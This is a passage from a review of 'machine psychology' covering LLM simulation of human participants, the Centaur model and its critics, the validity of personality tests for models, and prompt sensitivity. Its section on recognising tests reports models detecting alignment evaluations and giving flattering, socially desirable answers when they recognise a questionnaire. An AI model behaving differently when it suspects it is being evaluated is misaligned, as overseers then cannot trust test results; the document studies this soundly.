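The correlation is 0.98, but the model is wrong by one or two points on every action. It also gives the theft and the lie the same score, so a researcher couldn't use it to find out which one people think is worse. Even a model that gave −4 to every bad action and +4 to every good one would have a correlation of 0.93 in this example. When scenarios range from assault to rescue, a model can reach nearly as high a correlation just by telling good actions from bad ones.

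Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found a similar pattern in real ratings, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). They compared 940 people's average ratings of 60 situations with ratings from two models, GPT-4o and the text-davinci-003 model that Dillion and colleagues had used. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging may explain some of that last difference, since an average over many people can take fractional values that a single rating usually doesn't, but it doesn't explain why the models gave identical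 scores to situations that people judged very differently.

The pattern also appears in other models and on subjects other than morality. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (2026), four models rated words for qualities such as how easily each calls up a mental image. Their ratings on that quality correlated with people's at above 0.82, but the scores were distributed quite differently.

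Models also vary too little from one answer to the next. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and GPT-4o-mini rated someone who copied a classmate's answers in an exam. People's ratings averaged −2.24 with a standard deviation of 1.71, while the model's averaged −3.80 with a standard deviation of 0.17. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight studies with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all now superseded. GPT-4 came closest to people, but the models tended to exaggerate the effects that psychologists find in people, partly because their answers varied less.

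The small spread in the model's answers would mislead anyone who used simulated participants to plan a study. By a common rule of thumb, a study comparing two groups needs 16/d² people in each, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the true difference is half a point, the rule gives about 187 people per group with the human standard deviation of 1.71, but only two with the model's 0.17.

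Better questions may solve part of the problem. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that models recover the range of human answers better when researchers ask them to estimate the standard deviation, or the proportion of people who would give each response. The models were still poor at estimating their own error, so researchers could not rely on them to identify their bad predictions. Current models also still seem more decided than people in moral dilemmas. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study in which leading models had to choose which of several patients should receive a transplant. The models prioritised different attributes than people do and showed little of people's indecision.

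Harding and colleagues, as summarised by Schröder and colleagues, make a more general objection. Even if a model matched people in almost every case, researchers would have to check each new result against human data, and they would then no longer need the model's. This is a strong argument against replacing participants in a final study, but a much weaker one against using a model to choose between twenty versions of a questionnaire, because people will answer the chosen version anyway and a bad choice will show up then.

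### Predicting questionnaire answers in advance

Some of the best evidence for forecasting comes from predictions that researchers record before they collect answers. In August 2026 the technology site TechRadar published *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, a story about *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models*, a paper by Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy in the journal iScience.

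Monsa and her colleagues had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires. One drew on the DSM-5, the manual that psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, and the other on an astrology textbook. The publisher's announcement, in Therapy Toronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people’s responses*, gives "finds it easy to trust people" as an example item. GPT-4 then estimated the average answer to each item on a five-point scale, and how strongly the answers to each pair of items would correlate. Afterwards, 600 people filled in both questionnaires and an established personality test.

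TechRadar reports the following correlations between GPT-4's estimates and the results.

| What GPT-4 estimated | DSM-5 items | Astrology items |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer to each item | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between pairs of items | 0.74 | 0.69 |

GPT-4 could not have memorised these results, because the items were new and nobody had answered them before. The study is therefore better protected against contamination than studies that reuse published scenarios. But the figures are correlations, so they don't show how far the estimates were from the true averages. A correlation of 0.71 also leaves about half of the variation between items unexplained.

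GPT-4 predicted average answers better for the astrology items, even though people's answers to those items did not group into the traits that astrology describes. A model can therefore predict average answers to a questionnaire that does not measure what it is meant to measure. Monsa and colleagues caution that predicting averages does not establish that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals, and they expect weaker results in other languages and cultures.

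Related work with newer models supports the forecasting claim. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a specialised network predicted these correlations better than the vast majority of both laypeople and academic experts.

In both studies, researchers asked the models to make predictions about people in general. A simulated participant, by contrast, has to answer as one person would, and a group of them has to vary as people do. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) likewise argue in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* that simulated personality data must reproduce the variability of human answers and the relationships between traits, as well as plausible scores.

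### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Most theories in cognitive science cover one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles, but not how they learn or plan. Binz and colleagues wanted a single model that could predict behaviour in any experiment a researcher can describe in words, as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition.

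They first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each person's session as a text that gives the instructions and then records every choice and its outcome. A session with two slot machines might include the line "You press C and get −8 points".

They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices in these texts. They left the original weights unchanged and added small trainable components equal to 0.15 per cent of the model's parameters. Only errors in predicting the participants' responses counted in training, so Centaur learned to predict what people chose rather than how psychologists write instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

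For each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Their measure was the average negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the choice that the person actually made. Lower values are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and a collection of specialised cognitive models scored 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

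Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on three experiments that were missing from its training data. The first was the two-step task with magic carpets in place of spaceships. The second was a bandit task with three options, whereas the closest training experiments had two. The third was a set of logic questions based on a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning. The table converts the scores into typical probabilities (e^(−NLL)), which are easier to interpret.

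| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Bandit with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time with two options and 33 per cent with three. No model could reach 100 per cent, because people's choices are partly unpredictable. Centaur leads consistently, though by only about six percentage points on the carpet version. Llama's results are perhaps as striking, because it had no training on Psych-101 and still came within about one point of the specialised models on the familiar experiments.

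In all these tests, the models predicted a person's next choice from a prompt that included the person's earlier ones. A model might do well just by predicting that someone who keeps pressing the same button will press it again. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur on its own, with its own earlier choices in the prompt, which they consider a much stronger test.

Binz and colleagues did this with the two-armed bandit on which GPT-3 had shown no directed exploration. Centaur earned about as much as people (an average of 54.1 against 52.8) and showed a similar amount of directed exploration. In the two-step task, some simulated runs were purely model-free, some purely model-based and others a mixture, much as with people. Centaur therefore reproduced some of the variety that ordinary chat models lack. This variety matters because Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to estimate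 how many participants a study needs.

Centaur was also worse at predicting behaviour that was not human. In an earlier study, people predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent in economic games. Like those participants, Centaur did much better with the human moves, predicting 64 per cent of them correctly, compared with 35 per cent of the artificial agent's.

Others have since extended the method. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies it to much smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model on Psych-101, then trains it again to predict how the same individual will behave across different tasks. Binz and colleagues had named individual differences as a gap in their data, which leave out most information about participants' ages, personalities and circumstances.

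### Centaur and brain activity

Binz and colleagues tested whether learning to predict choices had made Centaur's internal activity more like human brain activity, even though they had never trained it on brain data. They used recordings from an earlier study in which 94 people each made 300 choices in the two-step task inside an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. They gave Centaur the same trials and recorded the numbers its layers produced before each choice and after each outcome. They then fitted a regression for each person and brain region to predict the brain activity from those numbers.

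Predictions from Centaur's internal activity were consistently more accurate than predictions from Llama's. A conventional cognitive model did much worse than either. Binz and colleagues attribute this gap to the richness of Centaur's internal representations, but that richness also makes the comparison hard to interpret. Each layer of a large network produces thousands of numbers, and a regression is much more likely to find some that track brain activity among these than among the few variables of a cognitive model. The comparison with Llama is fairer because the two networks are the same size.

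A second analysis used recordings of five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences, mainly to check that the extra training had done no harm on an unrelated task. Centaur's correlations with brain activity were 0.007 higher than Llama's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but the difference was not significant in any single layer. The evidence that training on choices made the network more brain-like therefore comes almost entirely from the two-step task. Better prediction of brain activity also doesn't by itself show that the network and the brain share a mechanism.

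### The dispute over Centaur

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, consider Psych-101 a valuable resource but reject most of what its creators conclude from Centaur. They object that Centaur was never severely tested, lacks basic human limits, and explains nothing.

A severe test is one that a model would probably fail if the claim about it were false. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues had already argued in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that researchers who compare neural networks with people rarely use such tests, and that opaque models with many adjustable parameters especially need them. They think it is unclear whether Centaur reproduces many of the effects that psychologists use to choose between theories.

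A model can have a good average NLL and still miss the effect that an experiment was designed to find. Suppose people choose the first of two options 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 70 per cent in another. A model that predicts 75 per cent in both conditions misses this difference, but its average NLL is 0.562, compared with 0.556 for a model that predicts both rates correctly. That gap is less than 0.01, while Centaur's average lead over the specialised models was 0.13.

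The paper by Binz and colleagues contains a partial answer. They had Centaur play on its own in simulations and looked for particular effects, such as directed exploration, that it could have failed to show. But these simulations covered only three kinds of experiment. The tests with new cover stories and tasks were broader, but mostly used the NLL measure. Centaur has done worse when critics altered the materials. Its ratings diverged from people's when Schröder and colleagues made small edits that changed the meaning of moral scenarios. Neuroscience News reports that researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the questions in some of Centaur's multiple-choice tasks and concluded that it had learned patterns in the answers without understanding the tasks.

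The objection about human limits rests on two odd results. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. It could also be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers described both results in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story in Science (2025), and concluded that nobody can trust the model to generalise beyond its training data. A language model can access every digit in its prompt, so nothing in its design makes it forget the way people do. Centaur's training data, Psych-101, includes a digit-span experiment, but training on people's performance in it did not give Centaur a general limit on memory.

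Binz and colleagues have evidence that Centaur can help predict reaction times, though they didn't ask it to produce any. People usually take longer over a choice when they are less certain, so the researchers used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to estimate how long people had taken over each of nearly four million responses. Their statistical model accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 77 per cent using the specialised models and 75 per cent using Llama. This makes Centaur useful for predicting reaction times in ordinary experiments. But it doesn't rebut the digit-span result, and a researcher simulating an unusual experiment couldn't know in advance whether Centaur would respond like a person.

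The last objection would apply even if Centaur behaved like a person in every experiment. Bowers compares Centaur and people to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time although they work differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether Centaur's match with human behaviour shows that the two share mechanisms.

The best reply is a case study in which Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory. People in the experiment chose between two products using ratings from four experts of varying reliability. The researchers first prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain these choices. Its answer was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model, which fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study.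 Its AIC, a standard measure of fit where lower is better, was 181.7, but Centaur's was 72.5.

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new version scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read how it works.

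Centaur showed which choices were predictable, and therefore where the existing theory could be improved. The researchers found the explanation, the weighted average, by examining the cases. Bowers and colleagues could accept this and still deny that Centaur is a theory of cognition, but this example counts against their stronger suggestion that such a model has little to offer people trying to build such a theory.

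## The view that tests made for people measure something else in a language model

Bowers and colleagues doubt that Centaur works like a human mind even where it behaves like one. Other sceptics have a similar doubt about psychological tests in general. They think a test validated on people may measure something different in a language model, or nothing at all.

### Scores without traits

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compare giving language models tests made for people to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot had died. If the arm's motor vibrated at a constant rate, the monitor could give the same reading every time, but it would be measuring the vibration rather than a pulse.

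Sühr and colleagues call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Test developers gather evidence of validity in one population. For a personality questionnaire, they decide which traits to measure, write items for each, and give the items to a large sample, perhaps of English-speaking adults. They check how the answers relate to one another and drop items that don't work. They can then use a score to predict how someone from the same population will behave. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so the evidence doesn't apply to it.

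A human-like average score doesn't show that a test measures the same thing in a model as in people, because a model can get one without responding to what the items say. Suppose a model answers "agree a little", worth 4 points out of 5, to every item on an extraversion scale. Half the items are like "I am quiet", where agreement counts against the trait, so the scoring turns those 4s into 2s and the model's average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across five traits, so a researcher could conclude that the model has a human-like personality even though its answers didn't depend on the items. According to Sühr and colleagues, earlier work found this pattern in instruction-tuned models.

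### Seven requirements

In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) adapted psychologists' professional standards for testing people into seven requirements for testing language models. They then checked 25 studies published between June 2022 and September 2023 against them, including Binz and Schulz's study of GPT-3.

| Requirement | What researchers must show | What the review found |
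|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The test gives stable results for this model, including with other wordings | Several studies varied the wording or the order of options, but only one found evidence of reliability across orders |
| Validity | Theory and evidence support the interpretation of the score | Most studies gave no evidence |
| Suitability | The test fits what the model can take in and produce | Most studies made an effort, but none that adapted a test showed that the new version was valid |
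| Non-disclosure | The training text did not contain the test | Most took no precautions, and nine changed the items |
| Validity for every model | The test works for each model in a comparison | One of ten relevant studies analysed this thoroughly |
| Valid translations | Versions in other languages measure the same thing | Two studies used several languages, and one of them used validated translations |
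| Transparency | Others can repeat the whole procedure | Two of the 25 fully met this |

No study provided evidence that it met all the requirements. The grading was lenient, since one piece of evidence for any form of reliability or validity earned the top mark. But Löhn and colleagues collected the studies in 2023, when the field was new, and 17 of the 25 tested only GPT-3 or its successors. The review is therefore weak evidence about the quality of more recent work.

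Reliability is the easiest requirement to satisfy superficially. Löhn and colleagues point out that a researcher can get perfect agreement between repeated tests, whatever the test measures, by removing the randomness from a model's answers. Validity is much harder to show. Psychologists can check that a test engages the intended process in people by interviewing participants about how they reached their answers or by tracking their eye movements. Nobody knows whether a model's internal process is comparable to a person's.

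Some of the requirements also conflict in practice. A researcher who rewrites the items to avoid contamination can no longer rely on the evidence that the original items were valid. Of the nine studies that changed their items, only one, by Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues, showed that the new version behaved like the old one. In that study, answers to the new version of an anxiety questionnaire correlated with answers to the original and gave a similar total score. This is good evidence that the two versions agree, but they could agree without either measuring anxiety in a model.

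### Fourteen studies with GPT-3.5

A model's answers can also vary too little for an experiment to work. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found this in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, when they ran studies on GPT-3.5 from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated 28 psychology studies with new participants. They left out 14 that a text-only model couldn't take, for example because they used pictures. For each of the other 14, they collected about 1,000 answers at temperature 1 from text-davinci-003, the model that Dillion and colleagues had used. They recorded their analysis plan in advance.

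They could carry out the plan for only eight of the 14 studies. GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the eight original effects, while Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the same eight with people. A difference of one study is weak evidence about whether models can replace people, and the individual effects are more informative.

- In the original study of the "less is better" effect, people thought an expensive scarf was a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat cost more. GPT-3.5 showed this too, but with an effect size of 9.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.69 in the original study and 0.78 in Many Labs 2.
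- People think a teacher is more likely to call on them if they haven't prepared for class. GPT-3.5 showed a large effect in the opposite direction.
- An older study had found that people asked to award custody of a child, and people asked to deny it, both tended to pick a parent with extreme good and bad qualities over an average one. Many Labs 2 found the reverse, but GPT-3.5 agreed with the original. The model may have learned the published result from its training text, though one case can't establish that.

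In the other six studies, the model gave the same answer to a question that the analysis depended on in at least 99 per cent of runs. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to matters of opinion as if they had a single right answer. In every run, it chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 and answered that it was wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. In Many Labs 2, 17 per cent of people thought pushing the man was permissible. The model's answers were just as uniform when Park and colleagues told it to answer as people of various ages, races, religions and levels of education.

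An experimenter can't study what makes people choose the kiss or the money if everyone chooses the kiss. The problem also went beyond a few badly worded questions. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, six of nine uniform answers persisted, which they defined as at least 90 per cent of runs still giving the same answer.

The model's stated politics changed when the answer options were reversed. It described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6 per cent of runs with the original order, and as strongly liberal in 99.3 per cent with the reverse order, because it nearly always chose the last option. With both orders, it then gave right-leaning answers about which moral concerns matter, so its political label had little connection with the moral views that followed.

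GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and later models may vary more on these questions. But a researcher who used only one order for the politics question would have found almost perfect agreement between 1,030 runs.

### Whether the answers form traits

Personality psychologists can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they infer it from patterns in many people's answers to a questionnaire. People who agree that they make the first move in social situations also tend to agree that they make friends quickly in a new place, so these items form a group. Items about worrying form another group, only loosely related to the first. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding these groups, called factors. The way a questionnaire's items divide into factors is its factor structure.

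A simple model of an answer to item i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, αᵢ is a constant for the item, and εᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the trait influences the answer. If the loadings differ between two groups, the same score doesn't mean the same thing in both. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check for this before they compare, say, two cultures, and Sühr and colleagues want the same check before anyone compares people with models.

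Sühr and colleagues give the example of the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people, and 0.25 when they gave the whole 60-item questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times. When scores are standardised, the square of the loading is the share of variation that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers to this item and about 6 per cent in GPT-4's. They had to leave 18 of the 60 items out of the analysis because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

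Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, made a fuller comparison between people and language models. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One questionnaire measures six broad traits with ten items each, and the other measures "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

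The human answers did not fit the expected six-factor structure especially well, but an exploratory analysis found seven factors that mostly made sense. The models' factors were mostly arbitrary. For both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items (those where agreement counts against the trait), even though the items came from different traits. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to some items varied so little that the researchers couldn't run the analysis, and the other two models' answers to the dark-trait items were unsuitable for it.

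GPT-3.5 Turbo's high score on sadistic cruelty probably doesn't mean what it would mean in a person. The model's average scores on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage were higher than people's, which alone might look like a safety problem. But its honesty and humility scores rose along with its dark-trait scores, with correlations of about 0.4. In people, these correlations were between −0.33 and −0.57, as one would expect of near-opposites.

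Both studies treat repeated runs of one model as if they were different people, and this is their main weakness. The factors in a personality questionnaire describe how people differ from one another. If one person filled it in 400 times, the answers would vary with mood and carelessness. The usual factors might not appear, but the questionnaire could still describe that person accurately.

Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that even if a model is more like an individual, its honesty and its dark traits should not rise together. Sühr and colleagues report that in earlier work they gave the model different personas to create more variety, and still found no measurement invariance. These replies make the sceptical interpretation more plausible, but comparing many separately trained models would test it better.

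### Self-descriptions and behaviour

A questionnaire with an odd factor structure could still be useful if it predicted what a model does. Jung and colleagues found that scores for sexism, racism and morality did not predict this. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) asked whether personality scores predict a model's behavior.

They first compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning made the models' self-descriptions more stable and coherent. In the tuned models, for example, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, much as in people. This is some evidence that models' trait scores can have a human-like structure.

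Han and colleagues then gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks that research on people has linked to personality. In one, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earned rewards and bad ones brought penalties. Another tested whether the model would change its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

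Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction expected from people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with matches of 64 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent in GPT-4o and 82 per cent in the largest Qwen model, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

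For individual models, these comparisons rely on differences between runs. If a model describes itself in nearly the same way each time, its self-descriptions vary too little to predict its behaviour well, so a weak relationship is unsurprising. In a further experiment, Han and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately changing the self-descriptions. They told models to adopt an agreeable personality, using three styles of prompt. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to a user's opinion changed little and inconsistently. A persona that emphasised self-control similarly changed the models' self-descriptions without reliably changing how many cards they turned over.

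These findings support Hagendorff and colleagues' preference for experiments over self-reports, though the result for the largest Qwen model leaves open whether the gap is closing. Han and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which now include many of the most capable systems.

### Recognising the test

People in experiments often try to work out what the researcher expects, and may change their behaviour to fit. Psychologists call the cues that reveal an experiment's purpose demand characteristics, and sometimes use a cover story to hide them. A related problem is that people answering questionnaires tend to present themselves in a socially acceptable way, which is called social desirability bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes scales that psychologists use to detect this bias, with items such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make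 a mistake". Someone who agrees with many such statements is probably describing themselves too favourably.

Language models do something similar. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues split a 100-item personality questionnaire into batches and gave each batch in a new conversation. Larger batches made it easier to tell that the items came from a personality test. The table gives GPT-4's average scores on a five-point scale.

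| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction people consider desirable. Every model in the study showed this bias, and the larger and newer models within each family generally showed more of it. After seeing five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality test more than 90 per cent of the time.

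Salecha and colleagues also gave GPT-4 single items and told it that they came from a personality test. Its scores shifted about as much as they did with five items per prompt. This suggests that recognition of the test was an important cause of the shift in longer batches, although longer batches might also have changed the answers for some other reason, such as a tendency to keep answers consistent within a prompt. Agreement with every item can't be the whole explanation, because the bias fell by only about half when all the items were reverse-coded. The bias also persisted when the items were paraphrased or reordered.

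The answers were highly reliable by conventional measures, with internal consistency above 0.8 for each trait (0.7 is usually considered adequate). But a bias towards flattering answers can raise internal consistency, because it pushes all the items for a trait in the same direction. The same bias could also explain the coherent profiles that Han and colleagues found after instruction tuning. A model that gives flattering answers will score high on conscientiousness and self-regulation and low on neuroticism, whether or not it has any of these traits.

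Current models also recognise tests of other kinds. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would recognise a psychology experiment. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a current model will treat an experimenter's scenario as real.

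A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post about Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Salecha and colleagues measured both for personality scores by comparing prompts with and without the cue, and other researchers could use the same design with moral dilemmas or gambles.

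### New tests for language models

Many defenders of machine psychology accept much of this criticism, particularly those who prefer experiments to self-reports. A study can describe a model's choices without assuming a hidden trait, but researchers who use a human test to call a model agreeable or intelligent would have to validate the test again for models.

Greg Serapio-García and colleagues tried to validate personality tests for language models in 2023, and Löhn and colleagues call this work the most comprehensive of the 25 studies on validity. They compared models' personality scores with the traits that an established tool detected in text the models had written. Larger, instruction-tuned models gave better results. The evidence is encouraging, but both measures use what a model writes. Han and colleagues chose tasks that involve decisions, which may be why they found so little agreement.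 Serapio-García and colleagues also did not address contamination. Researchers remain divided. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports support in the literature for valid and reliable personality tests of models, but also cites several papers that argue against them.

A more ambitious response is to design new tests from scratch, an idea older than today's chat models. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) observed that developers could beat human intelligence tests by solving the puzzles themselves and writing the solution into a program. It recommended using the methods of psychological testing to build new tests of broad ability in AI systems.

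Sühr and colleagues recommend something similar for traits. Researchers would first find out how models behave differently from one another, then define traits that describe those differences and write items to measure them. Some human traits, perhaps including anxiety and trust, might be meaningless for models, and some useful traits for models might have no human equivalent. A new test would also have to measure more than a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, since these could explain why the same models do well on many different tests.

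Testing a language model has some advantages over testing a person. Researchers can repeat a test thousands of times without the model remembering it. They can also change the model's training and check whether its score changes as the theory predicts. If it did, that would be direct evidence that the trait affects the answers.

But they would first have to decide whether each model counts as an individual or a population, and which models make a representative sample. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them are versions of the same few. Time is also a problem, because developers may replace a language model within months, and psychologists needed decades of experiments to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory.

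## Whether answers hold when the wording changes and the meaning does not

A score is little use if it depends on the punctuation of the prompt, as scores often did in 2023. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words of each prompt and changed only its layout: capital letters, spacing, separators such as colons, and the style of numbering. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and with LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points. GPT-3.5's median gap was 6.4 points and its largest was 56. Layout also affected comparisons between models. When either the 13-billion- or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led the other by at least two points, a different layout reversed the lead by at least as much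 about 14 per cent of the time. These models are long out of date, and the tasks had right answers, unlike most items on a personality questionnaire.

### Options matter more than words

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether rewording a prompt affects answers differently when the question has no right answer. They used three sets of questions with right answers and three that ask for opinions or values, including the World Values Survey. They changed each prompt in seven ways and ran the versions on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0. They measured consistency as the share of versions that produced the most common answer. If a model answers "agree" to seven of ten versions and "disagree" to the other three, its consistency is 0.7.

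| Change | Questions with a right answer | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Labels of the options | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Answers to opinion questions were less stable, but mostly when the order of the options or the layout changed. Replacing words with near-synonyms made almost no difference to either kind of question. Order had by far the largest effect, which could occur if a model chose options by their position. For example, a model that always chooses the last of four options gives four different answers as each option rotates into last place, so its consistency is 0.25.

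The paper identifies the models only by family, so readers can't tell how recent or large they were. Because the runs used temperature 0, some of the changed answers may also reflect near-ties between options.

### Separating the persona from the prompt

A half-point change on a five-point scale matters much more if the personalities being compared differ by a fifth of a point than if they differ by two points. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, therefore measured both the changes and the differences between personalities in one experiment. They tested 13 open, instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. The models answered the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items on five broad traits, and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

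Each model played five personas from a public collection. One was Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who enjoys yoga and street photography and puts off reviewing her finances. A change of persona ought to change some answers. The researchers also wrote or collected five versions of each of four other parts of the prompt, which ought to make no difference:

- the wording of the persona's description;
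- the instruction, such as "Rate how much you agree with the statement below";
- the wording of the item, such as "Is talkative", "Has a lot to say" or "Is often chatting";
- the symbols for the options: 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, or x1 to x5.

Combining these versions gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for one persona and one item, or 3,125 for all five personas. For each prompt, Schwager and colleagues calculated the probability of each of the five answers from the model's token probabilities. They did not sample answers, so their results contain no sampling noise.

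To compare two sets of probabilities, they used the 1-Wasserstein distance. Imagine each set as piles of sand at five places, one step apart. The distance is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by the number of steps it travels. On a five-point scale, it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative probabilities:

W₁(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k = 1 to 4

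Here F_P(k) is the probability, under prompt P, of an answer of k or lower. An invented example shows the calculation.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under prompt P | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability under prompt Q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cumulative, P | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cumulative, Q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

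The gaps add up to 0.7, so the two prompts are 0.7 points apart. The average answer also rises by 0.7, from 3.0 to 3.7, because probability moves only upwards. The distance can be above zero even when the average stays the same. A model that splits its answers evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as one that always answers 3, but the two are 2 points apart.

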